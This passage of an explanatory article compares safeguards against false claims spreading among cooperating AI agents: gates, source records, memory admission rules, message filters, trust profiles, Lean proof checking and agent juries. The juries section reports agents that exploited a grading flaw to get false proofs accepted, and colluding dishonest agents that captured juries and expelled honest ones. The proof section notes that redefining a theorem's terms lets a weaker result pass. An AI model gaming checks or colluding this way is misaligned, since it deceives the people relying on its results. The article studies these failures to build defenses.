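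These results are all a best case, because the gates were given the answer key. A company using the pipeline would not have one, so its gate would have to find Boeing's costs in the filing. If the gate ran on the same model as the researcher, it might read the same wrong column. Still, looking up one number is a smaller task than writing a report, and a gate at the first handover has only raw figures to look up. It also acts before any later agent has used the number, which avoids the overcorrection that a delayed checker can cause.

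### Passing on the source with the claim

A gate needs a trusted reference. Without one, agents can at least keep track of what they don't know. Cao and Dou repeated their chains of five rewordings with a record attached to each claim. The record gave the claim's source and evidence, whether the evidence supported the claim, and which agents had handled it. Every agent had to return the claim and its record in a fixed format. Again, nobody could confirm or refute the claims, and no agent received new evidence.

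| One model at all five stages | Text only | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning after the first agent | 74.7% | 98.1% |
| Same meaning after the fifth agent | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Unsupported additions after the fifth agent | 31.1% | 2.1% |

The improvement is large, but its cause is unclear. Agents in the plain chain wrote free summaries, whereas agents with the record filled in a form that had a field for the claim. The agents with the record may have kept the meaning because the record marked the claim as unsupported, or because copying the claim was the easiest way to fill in the field. A chain that used the same form containing only the claim would separate the two explanations.

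The agents preserved the record less reliably than the claim. They returned the complete record 84 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the stage. If failures at different stages were independent, only 60 percent of the claims would have had a complete record at all five stages. A designer can avoid the problem by using ordinary software to pass the record along, so that no model has to copy it.

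Even a perfect record preserves only what the first agent put into it. Suppose the researcher in the Boeing example writes "71.2 billion dollars, supported, source: annual filing" without having opened the filing. Every later agent will pass the entry on unchanged, and the false figure will look more trustworthy than it would without a record. An ideal chain in Cao and Dou's experiment delivers a claim of unknown truth to the fifth agent still marked as unknown, because they did not measure whether claims were true.

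That is still useful, because an agent that knows a claim is unsupported can decline to act on it. A checker can also use the record to see where to look. With a page reference, even the writer's "cost headwinds" could be traced to a figure in the filing.

### Deciding what goes into shared memory

Records of where claims came from matter most when several agents write to a store that they all read. In Yu and colleagues' network, a GPT-5.5 agent accepted a claim about the invented Rowan fitness band after finding three articles that all went back to one promoter. A store could reject such a claim if it counted articles with the same origin as one source.

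*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules of this kind. Six agents worked for six rounds on invented scenarios, and a rule decided which of their proposed claims entered the shared memory. In one kind of scenario, either a true claim arrived with an independent report of the same fact, or a false claim arrived with a copy of itself, sometimes reworded. A separate agent then answered a question using only the memory. The table shows the shares of false and true claims that four of the rules admitted.

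| Rule | Qwen3.5 9B: false | Qwen3.5 9B: true | Claude Opus 5: false | Claude Opus 5: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited support and no contradiction | 100% | 96% | 67% | 53% |
| A model judges the claim | 100% | 100% | 47% | 44% |
| Two sources that are not near-copies | 31% | 13% | 25% | 11% |
| An authoritative source and no contradiction | 16% | 48% | 12% | 35% |

The rule that requires two sources admitted a smaller share of true claims to the memory than of false ones. The likelihood ratio (the first share divided by the second) was about 0.4 with either model. A claim that passed this rule was therefore less likely to be true than one that failed it.

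This result is surprising because the rule was designed to stop double counting. It arises partly because a true fact seen by only one agent has only one source, so the rule rejects it, as it would reject the decisive fact in a hidden profile. A false claim and a reworded copy of it, however, can look like two sources. The memory can log which beliefs each agent has read, but not which of them a new claim restates. The ratio depends on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers wrote, and a different mixture could raise it above 1.

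The last rule in the table did best. Its ratio was about 3 with Qwen and Opus 5, and the agent that answered from the memory gave the false answer 6 to 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 to 47 percent under the other rules that let it answer most questions. But the rule relies on sources being labeled as authoritative. It was right in 90 percent of the scenarios in two of the four groups, where an authoritative source eventually settled the matter, and in none in a third group, which required combining a background fact with later news. With Llama 3.1 8B as the agents, it admitted 13 percent of true claims and 14 percent of false ones. None of the rules that a real system could use was reliable at keeping out false claims in all three forms that Li and colleagues tried, which were exact copies, reworded copies, and reworded copies with an authoritative label.

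Removing duplicates, a common feature of memory software, did not help either. The product Mem0 merged most of the repeated claims from the Gemma and Llama agents, but its memory held a false belief about as often as a memory without this feature. Once a false belief was in the memory and nothing contradicted it, the reader asserted it 97 to 99 percent of the time. The reader had no other information, so believing what it found was reasonable. A safeguard for such a reader has to act before the claim is stored, or keep the objections to the claim in the memory too.

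### Screening every message

Xie and colleagues put a filter between agents that sorts individual claims into confirmed, contradicted and uncertain, and records which messages they came from. It runs as an add-on to the messaging software and leaves the team's structure unchanged. In every operating mode, the filter prevented a planted error from taking hold by the end in at least 89 percent of runs. In their tests without it, an outdated notice reached every agent in five of six frameworks.

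Their equation helps to explain how strict a filter has to be. If a filter stops a share $q$ of the messages that carry a false claim, the chance of passing it on falls from $\beta$ to $\beta(1-q)$, and the claim dies out in the long run only if

$$\beta(1-q)\,\rho(A) < \delta.$$

In the all-to-all teams, the fitted value of $\beta\,\rho(A)$ was 1.48 and that of $\delta$ was 0.025, so the filter would have to stop more than 98 percent of the messages. Those values come from a codeword that agents had no reason to reject, and a false claim that some agents can recognise would need less filtering. A filter that stopped only 80 percent of the messages would still slow the codeword's early growth from a factor of about 2.5 per round to about 1.3, which may be enough if the team finishes in a few rounds.

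The formula treats each message as a new chance to catch the claim. A real filter that misjudges a claim once will probably misjudge it again, as the three gates did, so in the runs where it fails, it may never catch the claim.

False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose agents exchange 200 claims, four of them false, and a filter flags 90 percent of the false claims and 5 percent of the true ones. It will flag about four false claims and ten true ones. If the system blocks everything flagged, the team will lose ten pieces of correct information, possibly including the fact that only one agent knew. This is a reason to put uncertain claims in a separate category and pass them on with a warning. The observers in the turnip experiment showed similar caution, rarely endorsing either witness. The warning must stay attached to the claim, or the next agent will repeat the claim without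 it.

### Judging the speaker by past performance

When nobody can check a claim in time, agents can consider who is making it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that models tend to follow misleading peers partly because they are inclined to agree and partly because they can't tell which peers are reliable. The researchers therefore gave models a history of earlier exchanges. The model builds a profile of each peer from this history, then uses the profiles to answer. The researchers also added extra rewards during training, meant to improve this process.

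With this method, a model with 4 billion parameters outperformed a model from the same family with 30 billion that didn't use the history. The more accurately a model judged its peers, the better its answers tended to be. These results suggest that agents can learn to use a record of performance, but they don't show that the smaller model would still do better if both used the history.

Any such profile assumes that future reports will resemble past ones. Trpin and colleagues' trust formula can be used to work out what happens if they don't. If an agent has been right $R$ times and wrong $W$ times, the formula puts the odds that its next report is right at

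$$\frac{R+1}{W+1}.$$

A coordinator should act on a report if these odds are higher than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. After fifty correct reports and no errors, the odds are 51 to 1. If each report earned the coordinator 1, it has gained 50 and will risk a loss of up to 51 on the next report. A speaker that is honest fifty times and then lies about something important can therefore wipe out the coordinator's entire gain. The lie lowers the odds only to 51 to 2, so the coordinator will still risk a loss of 25 on the following report.

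An agent that guesses only at rare facts builds the same record without planning to, as long as the questions are easy.

Keeping a separate record for each kind of question helps against this. The formula then gives an agent with no record on high-stakes questions even odds of being right on them, however well it did on easy ones. But important decisions are rare, so the record on them grows slowly. The coordinator also has to find out afterwards whether each report was right, and many agents never find out. For decisions with large possible losses, it is safer to check the claim itself, whoever made it.

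### Claims that come with a proof

In mathematics, agents hardly need to trust one another. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks a proof step by step and accepts it only if each step follows from the rules, regardless of the author's reputation or confidence.

If one agent proves a lemma (a minor result on the way to a theorem), a second agent that wants to use it needs to read only its statement, because Lean's kernel has already checked the proof. When the second agent submits its own proof, the kernel checks that it has used the lemma correctly. An agent can also postpone a lemma by writing "sorry" in place of its proof. Lean then records which results depend on the unproved lemma, so agents don't have to remember to pass this information on. A single command lists every unproved assumption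 behind a theorem, however many agents have worked on it.

Errors don't accumulate as they do in a pipeline, because the kernel rejects a faulty step and the agent that wrote it has to try again. The team loses time, but no agent builds on the error, so an agent that fails in most of its attempts can still contribute.

Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, was a project of this kind. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. A reader who wants to rely on the result can check that this one-line statement matches its formal version and let the kernel check the very long proof.

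Separate teams can cooperate in the same way. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) describes researchers who each ran their own agents, with different models and software, and shared the results. Lean checked full and partial solutions, while notes about ideas went through only a review. Every four hours, the teams met on a forum to discuss conjectures that nobody had verified. Unfounded suggestions do little harm in such a system, and may help, because everyone can see which statements have a proof.

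### What a checked proof can leave open

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement is the one people had in mind. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gives the example of a theorem that a certain number is the greatest in a set. If somebody redefines "greatest" to mean only "belongs to the set", the theorem looks the same but means much less, and an agent can prove it without showing that no other member is larger.

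Checkers therefore compare more than the text. *Eureka* (2026), a service that writes Lean proofs for researchers, builds the original file and the agent's version separately and confirms that the theorem and every definition it uses are unchanged. In Lwin's system, a second agent reviews each proof without seeing the first agent's reasoning. On 672 problems from a mathematics competition, this reviewer accounted for $1.20 of the average $4.72 cost per problem. It approved all but ten of the accepted proofs in the first round.

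Unproved assumptions can also enter a proof through other people's work. On 100 software verification tasks, all the proofs that Claude Opus 5 produced at a high effort setting satisfied the benchmark's rules, but eleven relied on something beyond Lean's three standard axioms, in some cases because a lemma in the surrounding project had no complete proof. With Lwin's system, the number fell to four.

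These comparisons protect a statement from later changes but can't help if it was wrong from the start. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS OPEN*, had models work on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which another group had translated into Lean with a language model. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them. A second checker then rejected its solutions to five conjectures because their Lean versions had a defect, and accepted two other solutions that the first checker had lacked the resources to finish checking. Adamczewski thinks at least some of the remaining conjectures probably don't match their intended meaning, and that faulty versions are likely to be easier to settle. If so, faulty versions will be overrepresented among the successes.

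Most of what agents tell one another has no formal version. Lean could confirm that a rise from 65.7 to 71.2 billion dollars is about 8.4 percent, but not that Boeing's costs were 71.2 billion. A proof does not test its premises, so somebody still has to check whether they are true.

### Juries of agents

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 conjectures in Lean and shared accepted proofs in a library. False proofs that the grading program had accepted spread through this library. About 14 percent of the agents used the trick that got them accepted, 62 percent never noticed it, and 24 percent objected by auditing proofs, warning others or filing complaints. These agents objected without being asked, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over.

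A second DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, gave agents the means to act on such objections. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the study again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures, in more than 200 simulations. When agents had no means of enforcement, 44 to 50 percent of the proofs were fraudulent. When they could judge and punish one another, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender, without punishing any honest agent. The researchers had not specifically told the agents to monitor one another.

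The system failed when dishonest agents coordinated and made up about half the population. They took over the juries and used them to expel honest agents. A calculation that assumes jurors are drawn at random and decide by majority helps explain why the system fails near one half.

| Dishonest share of all agents | Dishonest majority, jury of 5 | Dishonest majority, jury of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | almost 0% |
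| 30% | 16.3% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Larger juries protect well against a small dishonest group, but not at all when half the population is dishonest. Each verdict also changes who can sit on the next jury, so whichever side wins the first few verdicts gains an advantage. If 50 of 100 agents are dishonest and juries with dishonest majorities expel ten honest agents, the dishonest share rises to 56 percent, and the chance that the next jury of five has a dishonest majority rises to 60 percent.

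Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted these takeovers better than ordinary peer juries, presumably because a bloc of ordinary agents could not vote its own members onto them. But relying on such juries means trusting whoever appoints their members.

The result is encouraging for mathematics, where a juror can examine a suspicious proof and find the error, but a jury asked about Hannah's turnip would have only testimony to examine. Agents built on one model can also vote as a bloc without colluding. If half of them share the same false belief, they will vote together and may expel the agents that are right.

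### Choosing between the remedies

The remedies differ in what a system must already have before it can use them.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates between agents | A trusted reference, such as the filing | Wrong figures before others build on them | Claims that the reference doesn't cover, and figures in an unexpected form |
| Records of sources | Software or agents that keep the record intact | Changed meanings, added details and lost warnings | False claims that the first agent labelled as supported |
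| Counting independent sources | Knowledge of who copied whom | One report repeated many times | Reworded copies; it also rejects true claims with a single witness |
| Admission by type of source | Accurate labels for sources | False claims from sources without authority | False claims labelled as authoritative |
| Screening messages | Access to all messages, and evidence to judge them by | Contradicted claims before they spread | Claims that the filter misjudges every time |
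| Profiles of speakers | Past reports whose accuracy is known | Agents that are often wrong | Agents that are reliable until it matters |
| Proof checking | A formal statement of the claim | Every invalid step | Statements that don't say what was meant, and false premises |
| Juries of agents | Honest majorities on the juries | Fraud that other agents can recognise | Organised blocs and errors that most jurors share |

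None of these remedies makes an agent less inclined to guess, as tests that reward "I don't know" might. Some of them work better together. With a record of sources, a gate can open the right page of the filing, check the claim, and replace the first agent's word "supported" with the result. Recording the source and checking the page at the first handover would have stopped the false figure for Boeing's costs before the analyst calculated a growth rate from it.
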